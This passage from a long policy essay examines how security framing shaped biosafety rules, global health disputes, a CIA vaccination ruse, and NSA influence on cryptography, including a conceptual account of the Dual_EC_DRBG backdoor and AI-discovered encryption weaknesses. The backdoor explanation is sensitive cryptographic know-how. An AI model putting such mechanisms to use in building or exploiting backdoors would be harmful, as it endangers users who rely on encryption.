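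The White House missed its September 2025 deadline for a permanent policy by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist, advised NIH on the drafts until it let him go in August 2025. He told Britschgi that officials had argued over how much the public could see and whether agencies could bypass the process "on national security grounds".

In July 2026 the administration finally issued the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for experiments that seek, or have a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, if they could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes are:

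- making an agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of life's molecules
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it survive or spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

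Scientists must first judge their own proposals. If an experiment might produce one of these outcomes, a single independent body reviews it and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared harmless. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Agency heads may request a faster, 30-day review for research "critical to national security", but the policy gives them no general right to skip review.

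On paper this fixes a weakness in the earlier rules, which let the agencies that paid for research also decide which experiments needed special scrutiny. Ebright had worried that only the restrictions on China would survive, but the final ban also covers American laboratories. The policy is still stricter on countries of concern, where it bars federal funding for all life sciences research, however harmless, while an American experiment loses its funding only if it is dangerous. Barring safe research because of its location may keep knowledge from a rival, but it does little to prevent accidents.

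Scientists disagree about how the rest of the policy will work. Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thought the results could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research of all kinds. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather invest in safer facilities and training. The policy does not cover privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money, though it encourages those institutions to follow similar rules.

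By December 2026 nobody could yet show that the order had made research safer. Funding agencies had until November 17 to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. The earlier suspensions stay in force until the guidance and the review body are in place. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the 40 suspended projects were still on hold in September. If Ebright is right about the virus experiments that NIH left off its list, the order has so far done more to stop research on tuberculosis than on the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic.

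## Infectious disease as an international security issue

Around 2000, health advocates and Western officials began to describe infectious disease as a threat to international security. This helped raise money and attention. But epidemic control abroad depends on people outside any bargain in Washington, such as a health minister who holds virus samples or a parent deciding whether to let a vaccinator in. Describing disease as a security threat gave some of them reasons not to cooperate. It did little harm to AIDS programs and more to influenza surveillance. Polio vaccination suffered when an intelligence agency used a vaccination campaign as cover.

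### AIDS at the Security Council

By 2000 about 25 million people in sub-Saharan Africa had HIV. Drugs that had sharply cut AIDS deaths in rich countries cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, so few Africans could get them. Campaigners and UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS program, wanted far more money for prevention and treatment. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the UN, put the disease on the Security Council's agenda. The Council had never held a meeting on a health issue. Vice President Al Gore chaired the debate on January 10, 2000.

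The security argument started with soldiers, whom experts expected to catch HIV more often than civilians and to spread it, because they are young, mobile and often far from home. Armies with many sick soldiers would be unable to defend their countries or supply peacekeepers. The deaths of teachers, police officers and officials would also weaken governments until some collapsed.

In July the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1308, warning that the epidemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". The Council's requests were modest by comparison. It encouraged governments to offer soldiers testing, counseling and prevention training, and asked the UN to train peacekeepers. The resolution provided no money or emergency powers.

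The predictions held up poorly. Alan Whiteside, Alex de Waal and Tsadkan Gebre-Tensae reviewed the evidence on African armies in 2006 and found that soldiers did not consistently have higher rates of HIV than civilians. Infection rates depended on the soldiers' ages, where they served, how far the local epidemic had progressed and how their commanders responded. In 2007 Paul Spiegel and colleagues compared surveys from seven African countries affected by war and found too little evidence to say that conflict increased HIV infection. Botswana, where about a quarter of adults had the virus, remained a stable democracy. Cheap treatment began to spread after 2003, so nobody knows what several more decades of untreated AIDS would have done to such states.

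### What the security argument bought

Spending on AIDS in poor and middle-income countries rose from about $1.6 billion in 2001 to about $10 billion in 2007, according to UNAIDS. Much of the increase came from the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 with a promise of $15 billion over five years. The US government estimates that the program has since saved about 25 million lives.

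Security arguments had some influence on PEPFAR. The 2003 law that authorized it listed infections among soldiers and peacekeepers as one reason to act. But Bush presented the plan as "a work of mercy", and evangelical Christians lobbied for it. The price of generic AIDS drugs had also fallen to about $300 a year, which made mass treatment affordable. Senator Jesse Helms, a hawkish opponent of foreign aid, had already come to support AIDS spending in 2002 and gave religious reasons for doing so.

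The choice of countries also suggests that security was a secondary motive. In 2002 American intelligence analysts named Nigeria, Ethiopia, Russia, India and China as the large, strategically important countries where AIDS would spread next. PEPFAR's original 15 focus countries included only Nigeria and Ethiopia from this group, along with Botswana, Namibia and Guyana, which mattered little to American defense. Russia and China could pay for more of their own treatment, so the selection is imperfect evidence of motive. PEPFAR would probably have existed without the security argument, though perhaps with fewer votes.

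The political scientist Stefan Elbe examined the ethics of the argument in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006). He agreed that calling AIDS a security threat could bring attention and money, but he saw several dangers:

- Responsibility could move from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV.
- Aid could come to depend on the donor's national interest instead of altruism.
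- Governments could treat their soldiers and elites first, because those groups keep the state secure.
- People with HIV could face more stigma, just as campaigners were trying to present the illness as an ordinary one.

Elbe concluded that securitization theory could not settle whether the benefits were worth these risks, but that advocates who knew about the risks could reduce them. In an article for the French research institute IFRI, he also argued that treating HIV as a security issue could bring the response up to the scale of the epidemic, and that armed forces could help to slow transmission. In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark discuss a stricter rule that would reserve the security label for fast-spreading diseases, because the label can lead governments to suspend ordinary rights. HIV spreads slowly, so it would probably not qualify.

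Elbe's first danger mostly did not come about, because civilians controlled the money. The State Department ran PEPFAR and spent most of its funds on clinics, drugs and prevention for the general population. "Safe" still meant that people avoided infection or got treatment. His second danger looks more serious since January 2025, when the Trump administration froze foreign aid and disrupted PEPFAR's clinics. The earlier description of AIDS as a threat to stability did not protect the program from a president who saw the national interest differently.

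### Indonesia withholds its viruses

Influenza changes constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. Since 1952, national laboratories had sent them to a network coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). *Navigating the policy landscape* (2026), a review of national rules on pathogens, describes this open sharing as the basis of global flu surveillance. The system came under strain when H5N1 bird flu began to infect people in Asia. It killed more than half of those known to have caught it, and governments feared it would evolve to spread easily between humans.

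Western politicians described H5N1 in the language of national security. In 2005 Senators Barack Obama and Richard Lugar warned in *The New York Times* that a pandemic could threaten governments around the world. A British government office compared the danger to terrorism. Elbe (2010) argued in *Haggling over viruses* that this alarm contributed to Indonesia's refusal to share its viruses, drawing on documents and more than a dozen interviews with people involved in the dispute.

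The alarm first led countries to rush to buy medicine. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, wrote that when she tried to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu for patients in 2005, rich countries with no human cases had already bought up the supply. Australia and Thailand shared some of theirs. In 2006 a journalist told her that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. Under WHO's guidelines, samples should not leave its network without the consent of the country that supplied them. Companies then offered Indonesia the new vaccines at commercial prices, and its government said it could not afford them for more than 220 million people.

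The alarm also made Indonesia's viruses valuable. Indonesia had reported more human cases and deaths than any other country, and its strain was unusually virulent, so a vaccine based on it would be especially useful. Supari recalled being happy to learn this because it gave her "bargaining power!" Indonesia stopped sharing samples in December 2006, and according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (2007), it withheld them for most of 2007 before resuming partial sharing that September. When WHO offered a better laboratory and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed, Supari refused. She wanted all countries that supplied viruses to have a right to the benefits rather than depend on charity.

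Supari also accused the United States of taking virus samples to develop biological weapons at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Elbe calls such accusations "outlandish", and no evidence has emerged for them. But Los Alamos hosted a database of influenza gene sequences that only selected laboratories could use. The United States had also recently rejected international inspections of its growing biodefense program, which made suspicions like Supari's harder to dispel. She wanted to evict an American naval medical laboratory, which later closed, from Indonesia because she suspected it of sending viruses abroad.

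Michael Leavitt, the American health secretary, accepted that both vaccine supply and virus sharing were legitimate concerns but refused to link them. "World health should not be the subject of barter," he wrote. He feared that if one country charged for samples, others would follow and vaccine development would suffer. Elbe points out that free sharing also suited the United States, which had vaccine factories and needed other countries' viruses.

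Security language was only one cause of the dispute. Vaccine factories could not have met demand however politicians described the disease. A 2009 estimate was that they could make 2.5 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic and would need four years to supply the world. Some Indonesian officials thought Supari was using the issue to distract from other failures, and standing up to the West was popular. *Avian influenza, ‘viral sovereignty’, and the politics of health security in Indonesia* (2014) questions the idea that Indonesia was simply defending its sovereignty, because Southeast Asian governments invoke sovereignty selectively. Many developing countries supported Indonesia, but Elbe found none that formally copied its refusal, even during the 2009 flu pandemic.

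The alarm also had benefits. Governments and other donors pledged $2.7 billion for pandemic preparation, and more than 140 countries wrote plans. But Elbe's evidence suggests that framing the threat in national terms made cooperation harder to secure. If Western governments needed the viruses to protect their own citizens, Indonesia could reasonably ask what its citizens would get in return.

In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which settled part of the dispute. Laboratories in the network agreed to share flu viruses with pandemic potential. A vaccine or antiviral manufacturer that wants those samples signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced or reserving 10 percent at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also contribute a total of about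 $28 million a year. Supari's successors got the link between sharing viruses and receiving benefits that Leavitt had opposed. But the framework covers only influenza, and its contracts apply to physical samples, even though scientists can increasingly make vaccines from a genetic sequence alone.

### The missing part of the Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 revived the same grievance on a larger scale when rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty meant to prevent a repeat. The United States had announced in January that it was leaving WHO and took no part in the final talks. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of their pandemic products as they made them, and would donate at least half of that amount. But the members left the detailed rules for sharing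 pathogens to an annex, and the agreement cannot take effect without it.

Countries negotiating the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement missed their first deadline and in May 2026 gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two proposals. African governments want countries or regions to keep control of their pathogens and data, and to let manufacturers use them only under binding agreements. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with different kinds of access for different users. Both plans include legally binding contracts, but the EU does not want every obligation to apply from the earliest stages of research. It argues that strict terms would slow scientists down, burden small companies and encourage users to get pathogens elsewhere.

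In 2016, Brazilian law slowed foreign access to Zika virus samples, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. Once the virus reached Puerto Rico, American researchers no longer needed Brazil's samples. Samples may therefore give a country bargaining power only before its outbreak spreads, when other countries most need early warning.

Governments also disagree about how quickly they must report a dangerous pathogen. Many, especially rich ones, want countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying one. Others want to assess the risk first, since a new virus in a remote animal population may not threaten anyone. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that developing countries could not accept a duty to share while rich ones refused to share benefits early in an outbreak (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026).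 Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns on the developing countries' side.

WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, opened the ninth round of talks in November 2026 by framing disease as a threat to all humanity, telling negotiators that "a pathogen threat anywhere can become a threat everywhere". Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, replied in terms much like Supari's, saying that no country wanted its response to depend on "charity", as Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. The round ended without a deal, though its Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators plan further rounds from January to March and hope to finish by May 2027.

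### The CIA's vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In Pakistan, the CIA used health workers without their agreement. In early 2011 it suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for collecting DNA from children in the compound, which it planned to compare with DNA from bin Laden's dead sister. The health workers Afridi hired did not know the purpose, and Pakistan's health authorities had not approved the campaign. One nurse reportedly got inside the compound, but it is unclear whether she obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the vaccination scheme in July.

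The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilize Muslims. After the revelation, they intensified their campaign against it and told parents that vaccinators could be spies. In *In Vaccines We Trust?*, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) estimated the effect using survey data on the vaccinations of 18,795 young children. They compared children born before and after the news, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. This method, difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between districts and changes that affected the whole country. The researchers counted only doses that an interviewer could confirm on a vaccination card, to avoid relying on parents' memories.

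For each standard deviation of additional support for Islamist parties, the share of children with a first polio dose fell by a further 5.8 percentage points. The shares with a first dose against measles, and against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, each fell by a further 5.4 points. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent in districts near the top of the range of Islamist support, relative to districts near the bottom. These large effects measure differences between districts, not the total loss across Pakistan, which was larger if parents in less Islamist districts also lost some trust.

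The researchers found little sign that vaccination fell because health workers stopped coming. The number and size of polio campaigns did not change more in Islamist districts than elsewhere, but parents there became less likely to take a sick child to a trained doctor. Polio vaccination rates also fell about three points more for girls than for boys, which fits the rumor that vaccines would sterilize girls. The CIA had not vaccinated anyone against polio or sterilized anyone, so the Taliban's propaganda must have been part of the cause. The researchers could not separate the effect of the propaganda from that of the CIA's ruse, which made the propaganda easier to believe. The decline was smaller among children born after mid-2012, when vaccination campaigns began to involve more religious leaders.

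Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was also associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year, nearly double the average. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers had case counts for only four years and one of them was 2014, when Pakistan had 306 cases. More than half of those cases were in the tribal areas near Afghanistan, where militants had banned vaccination, and the study did not cover those areas.

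Attackers killed about 70 health workers in a campaign of violence that began in July 2012. *Collateral damage from violent incidents* (2025), a study of attacks on polio workers, found that attacks, deaths and injuries in Pakistan increased substantially after the CIA's vaccination ruse, but this does not prove that the ruse caused the increase. *Islamist insurgency and the war against polio* recounts that Pakistani militants had already banned vaccination in parts of the northwest and murdered the head of a local campaign in 2007. American drone strikes had also increased their hostility. In Nigeria, where the CIA was not involved, rumors about sterilization led to a year-long vaccination boycott in 2003. The resulting outbreak reached 20 countries and cost more than $500 million to control.

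In January 2013 the deans of 12 American public health schools asked President Obama to stop using vaccination as cover for spying. In May 2014 his counterterrorism adviser, Lisa Monaco, replied that the CIA director had ordered an end to the practice the previous August. She said the agency would not use vaccination programs or their workers in its operations, or exploit genetic material obtained through them. The promise applied worldwide, but it was a policy rather than a law, so a later director could withdraw it. It also did not cover other kinds of medical aid, and parents in Pakistan had no way to check that the CIA was keeping it.

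## Cryptographers, the NSA and software vulnerabilities

Cryptographers, who design and test methods of encryption, have worked with the National Security Agency (NSA) since the 1970s. Unlike the Pakistani health workers whom the CIA used without telling them, they knew they were working with an American intelligence agency. They wanted unbreakable encryption, and they wanted software flaws fixed. The NSA could help with both, but part of its job was to break encryption and exploit flaws.

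### Two missions in one agency

The NSA protects the US government's communications and intercepts foreign ones. The two missions need the same skills, because only people who are good at breaking codes can judge whether a code is strong. The missions conflict when Americans and foreigners use the same products. A flaw in Windows can let the NSA into a foreign ministry's computers and foreign spies into an American hospital's.

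The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, sets civilian encryption standards. NIST had few cryptographers, and in 1987 Congress told it to draw on the NSA's technical advice. Companies around the world build NIST's standards into their products, so the NSA's advice affects people far beyond the government.

The NSA both strengthened and weakened the first major standard, a 1977 cipher from IBM called DES. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency helped IBM improve the tables that scramble the data. It also tried to cut the length of the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Outsiders suspected that the tables hid a *backdoor*, a secret way to defeat the encryption. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. An IBM designer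 later explained that the company had known of the method and kept it secret at the NSA's request. The real weakness was the short key, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

### Protecting users or defending the nation

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Where Computer Security Meets National Security* (2005) distinguishes two ideas of security that help explain this mixed record. Computer scientists developed the first, *technical computer security*, which protects individual users and their systems from damage, intrusion and loss of privacy. National security agencies and corporate owners of intellectual property promoted the second, which treats attacks on computers as a danger to the country.

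The two ideas can lead to different remedies. Nissenbaum, Friedman and Felten (2001), in *Computer Security*, compared them to the choices of residents in an unsafe neighborhood, who can protect themselves with metal doors and stronger locks or weaken the threat with constant surveillance and searches of suspicious people. Both may reduce burglary, but the second intrudes much more on everyone in the neighborhood. An engineer will usually want to repair a software flaw for all users. A defense official may prefer to leave it open and use it to watch people planning an attack, even though everyone else remains exposed.

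Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, describe cyber security as computer security plus securitization. They trace this securitization to a 1991 report in which American computer scientists warned that a terrorist might soon do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. They also note that officials can present such dangers as purely technical. The decisions then pass to experts, and the public has less reason to see them as political.

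### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The NSA had designed its cipher and kept it classified. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data that anyone with the chip's key could use to decrypt the conversation. The receiving chip would not work unless this block passed a check.

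Most academic cryptographers who spoke publicly opposed the plan, as did civil liberties groups and software companies. The companies expected few foreign customers for products that the US government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the check on the data block was only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until one passed, usually in less than an hour, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not decrypt.

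By 1996 the chip had failed, and in 2000 the government relaxed its export controls on strong encryption. The cryptographers had won without an ally in the security agencies, though they had a rich one in the software industry. The public nature of the dispute also helped them, because Blaze could test the chip and customers could refuse to buy it.

### A random number generator with a hidden key

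The NSA's next attempt was much harder to see. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four methods for generating random numbers, which programs use to make encryption keys. An attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The NSA had written one of the four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, and pressed for its inclusion.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for multiplying any point by a whole number to reach another point. The multiplication is easy, but for a large curve nobody knew a practical way to work backward from the result to the number. The standard contains two fixed points, P and Q. The generator starts with a secret number, *s*, and repeats two steps:

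1. It multiplies Q by *s* and outputs most of the digits of the resulting point's first coordinate.
2. It multiplies P by *s* and keeps the first coordinate of that point as its next secret number.

Some number *d* connects the two points, so that P = *d*Q. Outsiders could not calculate *d*, but anyone who had made one point from the other would know it. That person could take a single output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 bits the generator leaves out. The right guess gives the point *s*Q. Multiplying it by *d* gives *ds*Q, which equals *s*P, and *s*P contains the generator's next secret number. A little more output would confirm the guess, and the attacker could then predict everything the generator produced.

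Some of the standard's drafters knew where the point Q came from. In 2004 one of them told John Kelsey of NIST that Q was in effect a public key with a corresponding private key. He added that the NSA had forbidden him to discuss choosing Q another way, but NIST kept the method.

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible backdoor at a cryptography conference but did not accuse anyone of putting it there. The generator was far slower than the alternatives, so many experts assumed nobody would use it. NIST left it in the standard and allowed users to create their own points, but products had to use the published points to get government certification.

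In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a program, costing about $250 million a year, that worked to influence encryption standards and weaken commercial products, among other things. According to the *Times*, internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness that the Microsoft researchers found. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

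The NSA has never admitted to knowing *d*, and no outsider has proved that it did. But another intruder did exploit the design, using a backdoor meant for one government to install its own. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its firewall software. Researchers found that in 2012 someone had replaced Juniper's version of Q with another point, which would have let whoever chose it decrypt customers' traffic.

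### What changed after 2013

Within days of the first reports, NIST advised against using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft standard. A panel of outside experts told NIST to hire more cryptographers and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's research director, later said it was regrettable that the agency had kept supporting the generator after 2007.

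The episode also reduced the NSA's influence. In 2018 an international standards body rejected two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, after delegates from several countries allied with the United States objected. Outside researchers had found no backdoor in either. NIST was more successful with *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption meant to resist quantum computers, which could solve the mathematical problems behind most current systems. In 2016 it began an open contest in which teams from many countries attacked one another's designs. It published the first standards in 2024.

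President Obama had meanwhile asked five advisers, including a former deputy director of the CIA, to review American surveillance. In December 2013 they recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency within the Defense Department, because they thought its mission conflicted with the NSA's spying. They also wanted civilians to be eligible to run the NSA, and a different person to run Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. They thought the government should stop undermining encryption standards and fix most of the unknown software flaws it finds, keeping one for spying only in rare cases.

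Obama kept the same officer in charge of the NSA and Cyber Command and did not split the agency. In 2016 the NSA merged its defensive and spying branches, arguing that each learns from the other. In 2019 it set up a Cybersecurity Directorate, which gave defense its own leader again, though still under the NSA's director.

### Disclose the flaw or keep it

The advisers had more effect on policy about software flaws. The government already had a procedure for deciding which flaws to reveal, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but had rarely used it. In 2014 the White House said it would normally disclose flaws, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement. It published the rules in 2017.

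An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the manufacturer reports it to a board with members from about ten departments, including Commerce and Homeland Security. The NSA runs the board's secretariat. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely a rival is to find the same flaw, how easily users could install a repair, and how useful the flaw is to spies and police. If the members cannot agree, they vote, and a department that objects can appeal to the National Security Council. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

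The rules exempt flaws that agencies have promised contractors or foreign partners to keep secret. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock an attacker's iPhone and then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

Much of the argument depends on how often two parties find the same flaw. If they rarely do, keeping a flaw secret puts the public at little risk. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a private collection of about 200 flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discover roughly 6 percent of such a stockpile each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records in the same year and estimated a rate of 15 to 20 percent. RAND's figure is probably too low for flaws in general, because it comes from flaws that someone had managed to keep secret.

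### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The best-known software flaw that the NSA exploited became known outside the agency because of a theft. EternalBlue, a tool that exploited an error in the way Windows shares files, let an intruder take control of a computer without its user clicking on anything. One former employee compared the results to "fishing with dynamite", and *The Washington Post* reported that the agency used the tool for more than five years.

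In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw that one of its tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. On May 12 the WannaCry attack used it to spread, locking people's files while the attackers demanded $300 in bitcoin. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a British researcher found a way to stop it. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

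Britain's National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported the harm to the health service in England:

| | Official figure |
|---|---|
| Hospital and other NHS trusts disrupted | at least 80 of 236 |
| Of those, trusts with infected computers | 34 |
| General practices infected | 595 |
| Appointments known to have been canceled | 6,912 |
| Estimated total of canceled appointments | more than 19,000 |

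Ambulances in five areas had to take some patients to other hospitals. In 2018 the health department estimated the cost at £92 million, mostly for restoring computer systems.

The NSA was not the only one at fault. The health service's own technology agency had told hospitals in March and April to install the patch, and most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that had one. But earlier disclosure would probably have prevented much of the damage, because hospitals would have had years to install the patch instead of two months. Windows XP machines would also have received it routinely, since Microsoft supported XP until 2014.

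NSA officials used the phrase "nobody but us" for weaknesses they thought safe to keep. The secret number in Dual_EC_DRBG fit that description fairly well as long as the NSA could guard it. EternalBlue never did, because any skilled hacker could have found the same error, and anyone who stole the tool could use it. The officials considered a flaw safe for Americans if their rivals could not exploit it, while cryptographers consider any system with a known, unrepaired flaw unsafe.

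### The NSA as a defender

The NSA has also helped fix many software flaws. In January 2020 it reported a serious flaw in how Windows 10 checks digital certificates, which would have let attackers pass off malicious software as genuine. For the first time, the agency allowed Microsoft to credit it publicly. In 2021 it reported critical flaws in Microsoft's email servers. It also regularly publishes advice on particular attackers. In October 2026, for example, it joined the FBI and other agencies in explaining how to counter hackers linked to the Chinese government.

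The government's disclosure totals are hard to interpret. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws it had internally reviewed in products made or used in the United States. It did not say how long it had used the flaws before disclosing them, or how serious the rest were. The government later reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws through the interagency process in 2023, but did not report how many it had withheld.

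### Gold Eagle

By 2026 AI models were finding software flaws faster than people could repair them. On July 14 the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to collect reports of flaws from government and industry, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists the Treasury, the Defense Department, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, open-source groups and infrastructure companies as members, and the AI company Anthropic as an expected participant.

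Gold Eagle fits the engineer's idea of security because its stated purpose is to get flaws repaired. But it cannot order companies to repair anything, and analysts quickly asked whether it would close the gap between finding flaws and fixing them (Hsiao, 2026, *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*). At the launch, the White House did not say which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the reports. A list of unrepaired flaws in American infrastructure would be as useful to the NSA's rivals as EternalBlue was, and the NSA could use some of the entries too.

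### Unpublished discoveries about encryption

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the cryptography and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate release that day, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat". It told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Schneier was surprised because the replacement algorithms are relatively new.

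Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. The centre is part of Britain's eavesdropping agency, so it has two missions similar to the NSA's. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said the centre had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

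Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

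The government has also influenced what the companies study. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic had stopped in October and Google in November. The NSA was considering further rules, which might require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government should make such decisions.

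There is a good case for some secrecy, because replacing encryption across the internet takes years and a published attack would help criminals and foreign spies before most users could protect themselves. The NSA also told people to abandon the weak systems, which suggests it cared about more than reading their messages.

A long pause in research is harder to defend. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, so Americans are unlikely to remain the only ones who know about them. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". Clearances could also exclude the companies' foreign experts, and some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own classified work.

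### What outsiders can check

Two days before the official warning, Anthropic published unrelated work on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Because the papers were public, outside cryptographers could examine them within days and concluded that the work did not threaten encryption in use. NIST (2026) reached a similar view and said it remained confident in the standards.

Outsiders have mostly had to guess at the secret discoveries. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA wanted removed and inferred that someone may have found a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves with an ordinary computer. A source Schneier considered reliable told him that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for weaknesses that nobody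 can yet exploit in practice. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

If an attack already works in practice, the companies could demonstrate it without revealing their methods by solving a public test problem that nobody else can solve. This would show which kind of encryption is weak, which the government has so far chosen not to say. A theoretical attack that still needs too much computing power would be harder to demonstrate this way.

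NIST is responsible for the civilian standards, but its December 3 statement did not name an algorithm and did not appear to address the secret findings. Soghoian therefore relied for technical information on the NSA, which many cryptographers have distrusted since Dual_EC_DRBG. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, with NIST speaking for the government. As he understands it, the outside experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. Only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses when the companies reported them.

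## Export controls on AI chips

*Export controls* are government rules that require a license to send listed goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. In October 2022 the Biden administration used them to keep China from buying the chips needed to train advanced AI. Cryptographers had mostly dealt with the NSA from outside the government, but the people most responsible for the chip controls joined the government and wrote the policy themselves. Several came from a research center whose main funder worries about global catastrophes. They lost control of the policy when a new administration took office in 2025.

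### Why chips, and for what purpose

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms over the internet, but chips are physical objects that officials can count and stop at a border. Very few companies can make the best chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The United States and a few allies can therefore decide, at least in principle, who gets the best chips.

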